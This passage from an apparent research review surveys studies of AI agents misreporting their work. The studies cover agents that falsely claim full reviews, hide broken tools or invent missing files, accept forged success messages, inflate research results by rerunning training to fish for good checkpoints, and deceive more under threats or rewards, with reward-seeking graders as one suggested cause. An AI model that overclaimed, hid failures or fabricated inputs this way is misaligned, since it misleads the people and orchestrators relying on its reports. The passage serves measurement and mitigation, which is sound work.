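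Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hardest to detect. Incomplete reviews overall missed 57.5 percent of defects, almost the same rate as those falsely claimed to be full. The false claim therefore probably didn't cause the misses, but it does harm by giving the reader no reason to look at the unread files.

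Agents reported 83 percent of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and only 2 percent of the others. But they could still miss a defect in a file they had read. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, its report restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. An orchestrator that checked the trace would see that the worker had opened the file, and could easily accept the report.

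### Requiring or forbidding subagents

In the main test, agents could decide whether to use subagents. Smyth and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they made that decision for the agents. Three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models each did the same five scenarios, running each scenario 20 times with an instruction to delegate substantial parts of the work and 20 times with an instruction to do everything themselves. The agents followed the instruction in all 1,200 runs, 600 of each kind.

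| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Average share of files touched | 86.9 percent | 97.3 percent |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0 percent | 87.3 percent |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9 percent | 69.6 percent |
| Reviews that touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Incomplete reviews with an explicit overclaim | 207 | 98 |
| Incomplete reviews with an omission | 69 | 85 |
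| Incomplete reviews with an admission | 66 | 12 |

Delegation improved the reviews and reduced the share of all reviews with an undisclosed gap from 46 to 31 percent. However, among reviews that were still incomplete, the share that didn't disclose the gap rose from 81 to 94 percent. With subagents, this share ranged from 83 to 100 percent across the six models, although the lowest figure comes from Opus 5, which had only six incomplete reviews.

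This rise doesn't prove that delegation makes an agent less honest. Orchestrators with subagents completed many reviews that a single agent would have left unfinished, so the incomplete reviews in the two columns aren't comparable. The averages also imply that an incomplete review missed about 23 percent of the files without subagents but only about 8 percent with them, and an orchestrator may be less likely to notice or mention a smaller gap. The increase came from the Claude models. The GPT models misled in more than 90 percent of their incomplete reviews with or without subagents.

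The experiment can't show whether a false claim began with a subagent or with the orchestrator. The researchers combined the files that the orchestrator and its subagents had read into one list, and the judge saw only the final message and the saved report. Suppose an orchestrator needs a subagent to read 40 files, and the final report claims a full review although only 35 were read. The subagent might have claimed to read all 40, which a check of its trace would reveal. It might have listed the five files it skipped, and the orchestrator might have left that out of the final report. Or the orchestrator might have forgotten to assign those five files, and the subagent's report could be accurate. The verdict would be the same in all three cases.

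Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a claim that contradicts evidence in the agent's own context. This definition is also hard to apply to orchestrators. If a worker falsely claims to have read everything and the orchestrator repeats the claim, that would still count as an overclaim, even though the orchestrator's own context may contain no evidence against it. The researchers saved the subagents' sessions, so they could compare each worker's report with its trace to find out how often this happened.

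The results differed in the main test, where agents chose whether to delegate. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 explicitly overclaimed in 56 percent of their incomplete reviews when they used subagents and in 74 percent when they did not. But they delegated more in some scenarios than in others, so this difference may come from the tasks rather than from delegation.

### Broken tools and missing files

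OverclaimBench uses tasks that an agent could finish. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed, because a tool was broken or a file was missing or useless. They named this kind of deception "upward" after the way human subordinates hide bad news from their superiors.

Their definition compares two judgments of the same work. Let $\Phi$ be 1 if the agent appears to have achieved the goal $g$ and 0 if it doesn't. *Agentic upward deception* occurs when

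$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

where $R_f$ is the final report and $\tau$ is the trace. In other words, the report indicates success and the trace shows failure. Despite the name, the agent doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone.

| What went wrong | What the agent did without disclosing it | Average rate |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The file-reading tool was broken | Gave an answer anyway | 62.5 percent |
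| The file didn't contain the necessary information | Gave a definite answer anyway | 76.4 percent |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file | 53.6 percent |
| There was no tool for downloading the file | Hid the failed download | 72.0 percent |
| | Invented the file | 22.3 percent |
| The file didn't exist online | Hid the failed download | 60.7 percent |
| | Invented the file | 45.0 percent |

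In the worst cases, the agent wrote a document, saved it under the requested name and then analyzed it as if it were the real one. An orchestrator that checked whether the file existed would find it. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if either its reply or the invented file hinted that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often created substitute files but labeled them, so it scored zero for inventing files that didn't exist online.

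Many orchestrators ask workers for answers in a fixed format, which may lead workers to hide more failures. When Guo and colleagues removed requirements such as choosing from a list or returning only a Python dictionary, in tests with three models, the share of failures that the agents hid fell from 88–95 percent to 48–73 percent. This may be because a strict format leaves no place to say that the task failed. Guo and colleagues also suggest that agents treat a short error message as a minor glitch and fill in what is missing. Explicit instructions to report problems and not to guess reduced the share of hidden failures from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent.

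The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The judge model also counted an answer as deceptive if the agent hid where the answer came from, even if it was correct.

### False confirmations from websites

An agent can also be wrong because a tool misled it. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested this with copies of seven kinds of website. Agents attempted each of 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once with an added problem that a competent user could work around. A program then checked the server's data to see whether the task was done.

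In one group of tasks, the site displayed a success message without carrying out the requested action. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, received the false message and declared the job finished without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the normal site.

Six agents failed 70 percent of the 504 runs with forged success messages. The forgery may not have caused all of those failures, because the agents also failed about 44 percent of all tasks on the normal sites. Introducing problems of all kinds lowered people's first-attempt success rate by 10 percentage points in a smaller comparison, and lowered the six agents' success rate by an average of 23 points on the full set.

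Checking an agent's report against the trace won't reveal a forged confirmation, because the trace contains a success message that matches the report. The agent or its orchestrator has to look at the order again to find the error. In most of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified for the six agents, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing.

Those results overlap only partly with false reports, because an agent can declare a run finished without claiming that it succeeded. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle long cases on behalf of patients, two reviewers read the final summaries without knowing how the runs had turned out. Of 717 summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32 percent) came from runs that had missed at least one required outcome.

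### Research reports that inflate their results

A report on research is harder to check than a list of files, because the reader has to judge whether an improvement is real and whether the idea is new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of such reports by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen.

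Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable achieved no real improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. In its records, Fable described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Fable mentioned the repeats briefly in its write-up, and only for some measurements, while Sol didn't mention them in its write-up.

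The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that these methods had little effect or copied earlier work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The main fault was omission, which an orchestrator has difficulty detecting if it knows less about the experiment than the worker does. The evidence covers only one research problem, so it shows that leading models can write such reports but not how often they do.

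### Pressure and rewards in the instructions

An orchestrator's prompt could make a false report more likely. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair had the same facts and tools, but one also gave the agent a reason or an opportunity to deceive. That version might threaten to replace the agent if it missed a deadline, offer it a reward, reveal that nobody would check its work closely, or give it two conflicting goals.

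| Type of task | Deceptive runs with neutral instructions | Deceptive runs with an added inducement |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10 percent | 51 percent |
| Coding | 10 percent | 37 percent |
| Long projects with updates along the way | 31 percent | 87 percent |

These are averages over the nine models, and some models changed much more than others. On long projects, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3 percent of neutral runs and nearly 100 percent of runs whose prompts emphasized success. A low rate under ordinary instructions is therefore a poor guide to how often a worker will deceive when its prompt emphasizes success.

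In the tool-use tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. Combining inducements did not always increase deception. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 an incentive alone, it deceived in 59 percent of runs. With all four kinds of inducement together, it deceived in 19 percent and openly refused in 57 percent, perhaps because the manipulation had become obvious.

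The researchers suggest that coding may have had the lowest rate because tests can expose a false claim, but coding tasks also differ from the others in many other ways. Claude Fable 5 judged all the runs, and its verdicts matched the combined judgment of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases. Most orchestrators have no reason to threaten or bribe their workers, so the rates with inducements are probably a poor guide to everyday reports.

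### How training could lead to overclaims

Developers train many agents with *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score from a *grader*, usually an automated one. Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents may overclaim because graders that can't check the work reward false claims of success over honest admissions of failure. The problem can be worse when the grader gives a whole run one score, because a high score then also reinforces any false statements in it.

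The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's o3 model, which made false claims about its own actions. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. This diagnosis is somewhat credible because OpenAI could examine how it had trained o3, but it applies to only one model.

Agents could also come to overclaim even if training never rewarded a false report. If the training tasks are so easy that the agent always does the work it reports, the grader gives the same scores to an agent that aims to finish the work and to one that aims only to report it finished. The two agents behave differently only later, when the work becomes long or tedious. Researchers have seen this kind of mistake in a video game, where an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

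The evidence for this second explanation is only indirect. Smyth and colleagues note that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found the most cheating on its hardest tasks. Agents also did not reliably overclaim when Smyth and colleagues tested them on simpler folders. But if graders reward false reports, agents should also cheat most when the real work is hard, so neither observation shows which explanation is right.

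Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader wants. They took an early and a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete the work.

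| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

The documents were the only planned difference between copies of the same version, so the belief about the grader very probably caused the gap, which grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Højmark and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can make a model give more weight to what the grader rewards. However, the experiment used unreleased versions of o3 and measured broken promises, so it supports a possible cause of overclaiming but does not show that this cause produced the false reports in OverclaimBench.

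OpenAI tried to correct the problem by training later models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. GPT-5's results in the tests by Guo and colleagues suggest this partly worked. It never hid that a file didn't exist online, but it hid 62.5 percent of failures to read a local file. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after this training was introduced and still misled in 94 percent of their incomplete reviews. Nobody has published the same tests on versions trained without it, so its effect is unknown. It may have taught the models to admit that a task is impossible but not that they stopped early.

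## Experiments on caveats and uncertainty lost in handoffs

A report can mislead even when the worker did all the work and every sentence is true. A worker looking for the cause of a software fault might find one cause overwhelmingly likely, or it might find three about equally likely and pick the one slightly ahead. In both cases it could write "The fault is in the login module." An orchestrator that reads only that sentence can't tell which case it was. A data field "cause" with the value "login module" has the same problem.

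### How a near-tie comes to look like a firm decision

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe this loss mathematically. Before an agent commits to an output, it gives each possible output some probability. Let $\pi$ be this set of probabilities, and let $\Phi$ be the step that turns it into the single output $y^*$ that the next agent receives:

$$y^* = \Phi(\pi)$$

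In their example, one agent gives three possible search queries probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. Another gives the same queries 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If each agent sends its most likely query, both send the same one, so $\Phi(\pi_1) = \Phi(\pi_2)$ even though $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are very different. Anything the receiver calculates from the query alone is the same in both cases, so it can judge whether the query looks sensible but not how close the choice was.

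Entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is about 0.33 bits for the first agent and 1.58 bits for the second, almost the maximum for three options. None of this difference remains once each agent has sent a single query.

The harm comes at the next step, when another agent treats the output as settled and builds on it. Shi and colleagues call this *confidence laundering*. In their example, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results list two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent reports only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. The next agent has no reason to ask which composer the user meant.

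This argument applies only to a receiver that sees just the output. An orchestrator could also run the worker again. If the workers in the search example sampled queries from their probabilities, two runs of the uncertain worker would produce different queries about 66 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the confident one. But repeated runs take more compute, and the orchestrator still wouldn't learn from them why the worker was unsure.

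### How much uncertainty a receiver can recover

Shi and colleagues tested what a worker could send along with its answer to preserve its uncertainty. They used Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, on questions from HotpotQA that require combining several facts. The model had to search the web for evidence. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers grouped answers with the same meaning. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the *semantic entropy* is

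$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Semantic entropy is zero if all 20 answers agree and rises as they spread over more groups. The researchers labeled questions with high entropy as uncertain, then tested how well a receiver could identify these questions from four kinds of handoff.

| What the receiver got | AUROC | Accuracy |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The answer alone | 0.618 | 70.3 percent |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7 percent |
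| The answer and a verbal description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2 percent |
| The answer and data from the model's internal states | 0.874 | 89.3 percent |

AUROC measures how well the receiver ranks cases by risk. It is the chance that the receiver rates a randomly chosen uncertain case as riskier than a randomly chosen stable one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The internal states are the numbers that the model computes while it writes its answer. They worked best, but many commercial models don't give access to them, and the receiver must be able to interpret them. A verbal description has neither requirement and achieved about two-thirds as much improvement. An orchestrator can use a single number to weight an answer when combining it with others, but the number can't show which part of the answer is doubtful.

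The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. In a breakdown of 600 questions, 79 percent counted as uncertain. If the test had the same mix, a receiver that always guessed "uncertain" would have matched the 79 percent accuracy of one given the verbal description. AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't reward always guessing the more common answer.

The experiment measured whether the receiver could detect instability in the worker's answers, not errors. A worker that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain. The results come from one small model, and the receiver was a program that predicted uncertainty, so they don't show how much an orchestrator's final answers would improve.

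### Summaries that go beyond their sources

Uncertainty that a worker has written down can also disappear when another model shortens the text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that broadened a conclusion by turning a result about the study's participants into a claim about a whole group, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

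In one case, the original reported that a procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients with blocked leg arteries. DeepSeek's summary called it a safe and effective treatment option for such patients. This small change in wording turns the outcome of one study into advice for future patients.

For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. The difference in frequency would be smaller. If 40 percent of the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, about 76 percent of the models' summaries would have. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original articles, but the experts were writing for other specialists, and press officers might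 do worse.

Most models drew broad conclusions more often when asked to be accurate. The table shows the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that had a broad conclusion. Twenty percent of the original abstracts had one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that forbade inaccuracies |
| :- | :- | :- |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 percent | 93 percent |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 percent | 80 percent |
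| DeepSeek | 46 percent | 87 percent |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 percent | 24 percent |

Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why the request backfired. It didn't mention hedges or the scope of the findings, so a model could follow it and still change "was" to "is".

These models date from early 2025 or before. The measure is also strict, since it counts a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as a broader claim, even if the evidence justifies it. Some of these changes might not mislead an orchestrator's reader.

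### Counting the hedges that survive

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured what happens to individual statements of uncertainty when a model summarizes medical records for the next clinician. Their 1,200 documents contained 9,184 findings with a phrase marking their certainty, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". Three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, summarized every document twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to preserve hedges and add nothing new.

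| | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to preserve hedges |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Findings that appeared in the summary | 50–55 percent | 59–68 percent |
| Of those, findings with the original level of certainty | 43–46 percent | 56–63 percent |
| Of those, findings stated as definite | 38–42 percent | 24–29 percent |

Combining the first two rows gives the share of original findings that reached the next clinician with their certainty intact, which was only 23 to 24 percent with ordinary instructions and 33 to 42 percent with the better ones. Almost all the changes in certainty made findings sound more certain. With ordinary instructions, the models made only about 2 percent of the findings they kept sound less certain.

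The models could often recognize the hedges they failed to preserve. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash short passages and asked how certain each finding was, it chose the correct level out of five 78 percent of the time. Telling a worker to keep hedges may therefore help more than teaching it what they mean.

About a third of the phrases counted in these figures were plain negations, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", rather than hedges. A program labeled the findings, and people who checked a sample judged 82 percent of the labels correct.

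Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *From 'May' to 'Is'* whether the loss continues over several handoffs. They had models paraphrase a sentence and then paraphrase their own output, up to five times. Another model judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase.

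Larger models weren't reliably better at preserving certainty. When rewriting scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56 percent of them and Haiku 4.5 changed 75 percent, but on radiology sentences their rates were nearly equal, at 27 and 29 percent. When explicitly told to preserve certainty, the models raised and lowered it about equally often, but they still changed it in around 40 percent of the scientific sentences. An orchestrator would then receive reports with about the right level of certainty on average, but many individual findings would be overstated or understated.

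Certainty is partly a matter of judgment, and the people who rated sentence pairs for Belem and colleagues agreed only weakly. Neither study counted hedges through successive summaries, as happens when a manager summarizes workers' reports and an orchestrator summarizes the manager's. If 44 percent of hedges survived each summary, 19 percent would survive two. The true figure could be higher if the first summary removes the hedges most likely to be lost, as the results on scientific findings suggest.

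### An invented example of two summaries

In this invented case, a worker tests whether version 4 of the Tarnbox library is faster than version 3. Its finding has four sentences, and the last three are caveats:

> Tarnbox 4 opened the test files 40 percent faster than version 3. All the files were smaller than 10 megabytes. With encryption on, the two versions were equally fast. Each test ran only once, so these results are rough.

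A manager shortens this for the orchestrator:

> Tarnbox 4 opens small files about 40 percent faster, though encryption may reduce the gain.

The orchestrator shortens it again for the user:

> Tarnbox 4 opens files about 40 percent faster.

| Caveat in the finding | After the manager's summary | After the orchestrator's summary |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The files were smaller than 10 megabytes | Survives as "small files" | Gone |
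| There was no gain with encryption on | Weaker: "may reduce the gain" | Gone |
| Each test ran only once | Gone, except for a hint in "about" | Gone, except for a hint in "about" |

The manager also changed "opened" to "opens", which presented the result of one test as a general fact about the software. The orchestrator then dropped two qualifications. It had no reason to think they were important, because the manager had made the most serious one sound minor. The user's system encrypts every file, so the upgrade will probably bring no gain.

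### Repeated rewriting and editing

With enough repetitions, models can lose the facts as well as the caveats. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Unlike studies that plant errors and track how they change along a pipeline, this one started with unaltered texts. One news story was originally about a lorry driver fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus had been fined in the story. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it.

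How much was lost depended heavily on the task. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, news stories lost facts more than four times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. Paraphrasing in English also lost facts steadily. Strict instructions reduced the loss, as did a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature near zero, translations through French lost a little in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. Peters and Chin-Yee also found fewer broad conclusions at temperature zero.

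A hundred translations by a small model are a poor guide to what happens when a report passes through one or two summaries. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested much stronger models on more realistic work. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. Each edit comes with another that reverses it. For example, a model splits an account ledger into files by expense type, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference is an error.

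After 20 edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of their documents' content. The average for all 19 models was 50 percent. Python code was the only field in which most models kept the documents almost intact. Four GPT models did slightly worse when given basic tools for editing files and running code.

About 80 percent of the damage came from occasional large failures, in which a single edit and its reversal lowered the score by at least 10 points out of 100, so the decline was less gradual than the average suggests. Between 38 and 55 percent of the runs by the three best models had at least one such failure. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors. Readers would probably find these errors harder to notice than deletions, because nothing appears to be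 missing.

The DELEGATE-52 results apply more directly to a shared plan or notes file that agents keep updating than to a chain of reports. One bad edit to such a file can mislead every agent that reads it afterwards. The 25 percent figure doesn't predict how much a chain of reports would lose, because the model in DELEGATE-52 is supposed to keep everything, while a worker writing a report is supposed to leave most things out. The model also edits the only copy 20 times, whereas a report usually passes through a few handoffs and the original trace may still exist. The scores measure changes to a document's contents and don't single out hedges.

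These models are from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The best GPT model scored 71.5 after 20 edits, while GPT-4o, which is 16 months older, scored 14.7.

### What a summary can afford to leave out

Summaries have to leave something out. An orchestrator that required every caveat would end up reading nearly the full trace, and a list of twenty trivial caveats could hide the one that matters.

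But a summary can be short without losing anything the decision depends on. *MaxIM* (2026) makes this point formally for models that keep a running summary of limited length. If the limit leaves enough room for everything relevant to the task, the loss can fall to zero. But the model can't recover a relevant detail it leaves out unless it comes across that detail again.

A practical test is whether the missing detail would change the reader's decision. The user with encrypted files doesn't need the 10-megabyte limit or the 40 percent figure. The orchestrator could have written, "In one test, Tarnbox 4 was no faster with encryption on, which your system uses." That is only seven words longer than its actual answer and leads to the opposite decision.

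The manager who weakened the caveat may not have known that the user encrypts files. The orchestrator can help by telling workers and managers what decision their reports will inform. If they can't know which conditions apply, it is safer to keep any condition under which the main finding would fail, and to cut background and method first.

A handoff can also mention a caveat but understate its importance. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied requirements that had to be met before an agent could act, such as security approval for sending a document outside a company, in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In 1,296 runs with six model setups, a reviewing agent correctly identified the missing requirement. Another agent then had to act on a handoff without seeing the full policy. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the next agent tried to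 send the document.

When the handoff stated the requirement directly, no agent took a forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, 97 percent of handoffs had weakened or lost the requirement, and agents took a forbidden action in 32 percent of runs. When handoffs deferred responsibility for the problem, 77 percent weakened or lost the requirement, and agents took a forbidden action in 61 percent of runs.

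Sun and colleagues then repaired damaged handoffs to see which details mattered. Without repairs, agents took a forbidden action 85 percent of the time. The rate fell to zero when the repairs added that the action must stop, what was missing, who could approve it and what to do instead. It stayed at zero when any one of the last three was left out, but rose to 7 percent without the instruction to stop. In a separate test, adding only the instruction to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81 percent to zero, while adding only the missing requirement reduced them to 73 percent.

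The experiment's design caused part of this effect, because the agents had been told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let a caveat alone stop them. Real orchestrators may be more careful. The result still suggests that a worker should state what a caveat rules out, because "don't upgrade until someone has tested the encrypted files" is harder to ignore than "encrypted files were not tested".

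Telling the receiving agent to check for authorization also reduced forbidden actions, from 85 to 2 percent. But the handoffs themselves did not change, and 95 percent still did not present the requirement as binding. Another agent that read the same handoff without that instruction could still take a forbidden action.

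## Experiments that plant errors or vary the team

Agents made most of the errors described so far on their own, so researchers had to find them first. A researcher who plants an error knows where it started and what the truth is, and can follow it from agent to agent. Other experiments keep the tasks fixed and change how the team works to see whether some arrangements let more errors through.

### False figures in a chain of four agents

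*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traces false numbers through a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from a company's official filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into prose, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's output, so the reviewer never sees the filings.

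The experiment used 140 questions about real filings. For each question, just after the researcher agent finished, a program altered two or three of the agent's numbers, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts up or down by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

In the paper's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from the true $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3 percent rise from the year before. The writer presents the rise as a sign of cost pressure from supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the reasoning. Anyone who later corrected the figure would also have to notice that the trend and its explanation depend on it.

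Singh and Pawar describe this as a process with four states. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived number, then part of a narrative, and finally "invisible" once the reviewer has approved it. They tested how easily GPT-4o, without sources, and a program with the correct figures could detect the errors in each state. In a second experiment, they counted how many false figures remained in the text when nobody checked it.

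| Output of | GPT-4o detected | Program detected | Still in the text (second experiment) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Researcher | 72.0 percent | 91.9 percent | 96.8 percent |
| Analyst | 60.4 percent | 73.1 percent | 92.2 percent |
| Writer | 53.2 percent | 65.0 percent | 65.9 percent |
| Reviewer | 50.9 percent | 67.1 percent | 60.7 percent |

Both methods missed the same 23.7 percent of the errors when checking the final reports. Singh and Pawar count these as errors that survived undetected, but some may no longer have been in the reports. In the second experiment, about a quarter of the false figures disappeared when the writer agent turned the analysis into prose, although a false conclusion can remain after the figure behind it is gone. The second experiment used a different model, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

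Like an orchestrator that reads a report without the trace, GPT-4o could judge only whether a number looked plausible. Four other models tried the same task on the researcher agent's output, and the best, Qwen3.5, detected 87 percent of the errors. All four were better at spotting altered percentages than altered dollar amounts, probably because a cost that is 20 percent higher still looks plausible for a large company. Singh and Pawar don't report how often the models flagged correct figures, so the detection rates alone don't show how useful such a reader would be.

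The experiment measures transmission, the chance that an existing error reaches the final answer. It doesn't measure how often agents make such errors, because the researchers chose how many to plant. If a share $e$ of a worker's figures is false, and a share $t$ of false figures reaches the answer, then a share $et$ of the worker's figures misleads the user. In the unchecked pipeline, $t$ was 61 percent, so if $e$ were 2 percent, $et$ would be about 1.2 percent. This estimate assumes that natural errors are as likely to reach the answer as planted ones. But a figure copied from the wrong year may be more believable than a randomly changed one, and Singh and Pawar didn't test changes smaller than 5 percent.

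### What the escape probabilities measure

The second experiment also placed a checking program, or gate, at each of the three handoffs. The gate compared the numbers with the correct values and attached a correction for the next agent. Singh and Pawar define the *escape probability* $s_k$ at handoff $k$ as the share of errors that the gate there missed. In their model, the chance that an error survives all the handoffs is the product

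$$P(\text{survival}) = s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3$$

| Handoff | Caught | Escape probability | False figures in the text before the gate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Researcher to analyst | 75.4 percent | 24.6 percent | 96.8 percent |
| Analyst to writer | 51.7 percent | 48.3 percent | 70.2 percent |
| Writer to reviewer | 10.7 percent | 89.3 percent | 24.6 percent |

The 89.3 percent doesn't justify Singh and Pawar's conclusion that errors are almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative. It is a share of all 346 planted errors, most of which were no longer in the text when the third gate ran. Assuming every error a gate flagged was still in the text at that point, the three gates missed about 22, 26 and 57 percent of the errors present. Errors still got harder to catch, but by much less than the 89.3 percent suggests.

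Multiplying the escape probabilities also works only if each one describes just the errors that got past the earlier gates. The product predicts that 10.6 percent of errors would escape all three gates, but 23.1 percent did. The later gates mostly flagged errors that the first had already flagged, and caught only about 6 percent of those it missed. All three gates ran the same program, so they tended to miss the same errors.

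Even so, false figures reached the final report only 16.2 percent of the time with gates, compared with 60.7 percent without them, and the number of reports free of planted errors rose from 26 to 96 out of 140. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value. In 87 interventions, the next agent dropped the false figure but didn't use the correct one, which left a gap in the report.

A single check at the end left 58.4 percent of the false figures in place, and Singh and Pawar infer that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But their end check could only detect errors, so the comparison shows that correcting errors works better than noting them. An end check that could send the report back for repair might have done much better, especially since it would also have had the correct figures.

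### Chains that revise the same answer

In another experiment, passing an answer along a chain seemed to reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten topics, including DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent after the first read the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The design includes chains with planted errors, but the main results concern errors the models made themselves.

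The researchers split each answer into individual claims and scored each one from 0 to 1 for lack of support, based on its similarity to reference facts and a model's judgment. A true claim can score well above zero under their formulas, so a score of 0.27 doesn't mean that 27 percent of the claims were false.

| | First agent | Last agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Hallucination score, two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 |
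| Hallucination score, three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 |
| Factual accuracy, two agents | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Factual accuracy, three agents | 0.789 | 0.769 |

Jamshidi and colleagues define an amplification factor as the last hallucination score in a chain divided by the first. It was 0.64 for three agents. This factor compares two points in the same chain, whereas error amplification as defined earlier compares a team with a single agent. Measured by factual accuracy, the longer chain made the answers slightly worse.

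The fall in the hallucination score may partly reflect which model wrote last. In the main runs, the average scores for GPT-5.3 and Llama 3 70B exactly match those for the first and third positions, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama third. When the researchers tried all six possible orders, final scores were 0.26 to 0.27 with Llama last and 0.33 to 0.34 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 still did better when it went last than when it went first, so reading earlier answers probably helped somewhat.

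Tracking individual claims from one agent to the next shows how the error score fell. The agents corrected 35 percent of these claims, weakened 19 percent, and deleted 11 percent. They left 21 percent as unsupported as before, made 7 percent worse, and introduced errors into another 4 percent, which had been correct. An agent can therefore lower the error score by either correcting or deleting a claim, so an orchestrator that deletes whatever looks doubtful would score well while telling the user less.

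In both experiments, many errors disappeared from the chain even when no agent was assigned to check for them, but a substantial share got through. The errors that disappeared were not necessarily corrected. The experiments differed in what the later agents could check. A model can often recognize a false statement about photosynthesis from its training, but the agents in Singh and Pawar's pipeline could not check Boeing's costs without the filing. This suggests that an orchestrator is more likely to catch a worker's error about general knowledge than one about a file that only the worker has read.

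### From pipelines to hierarchies

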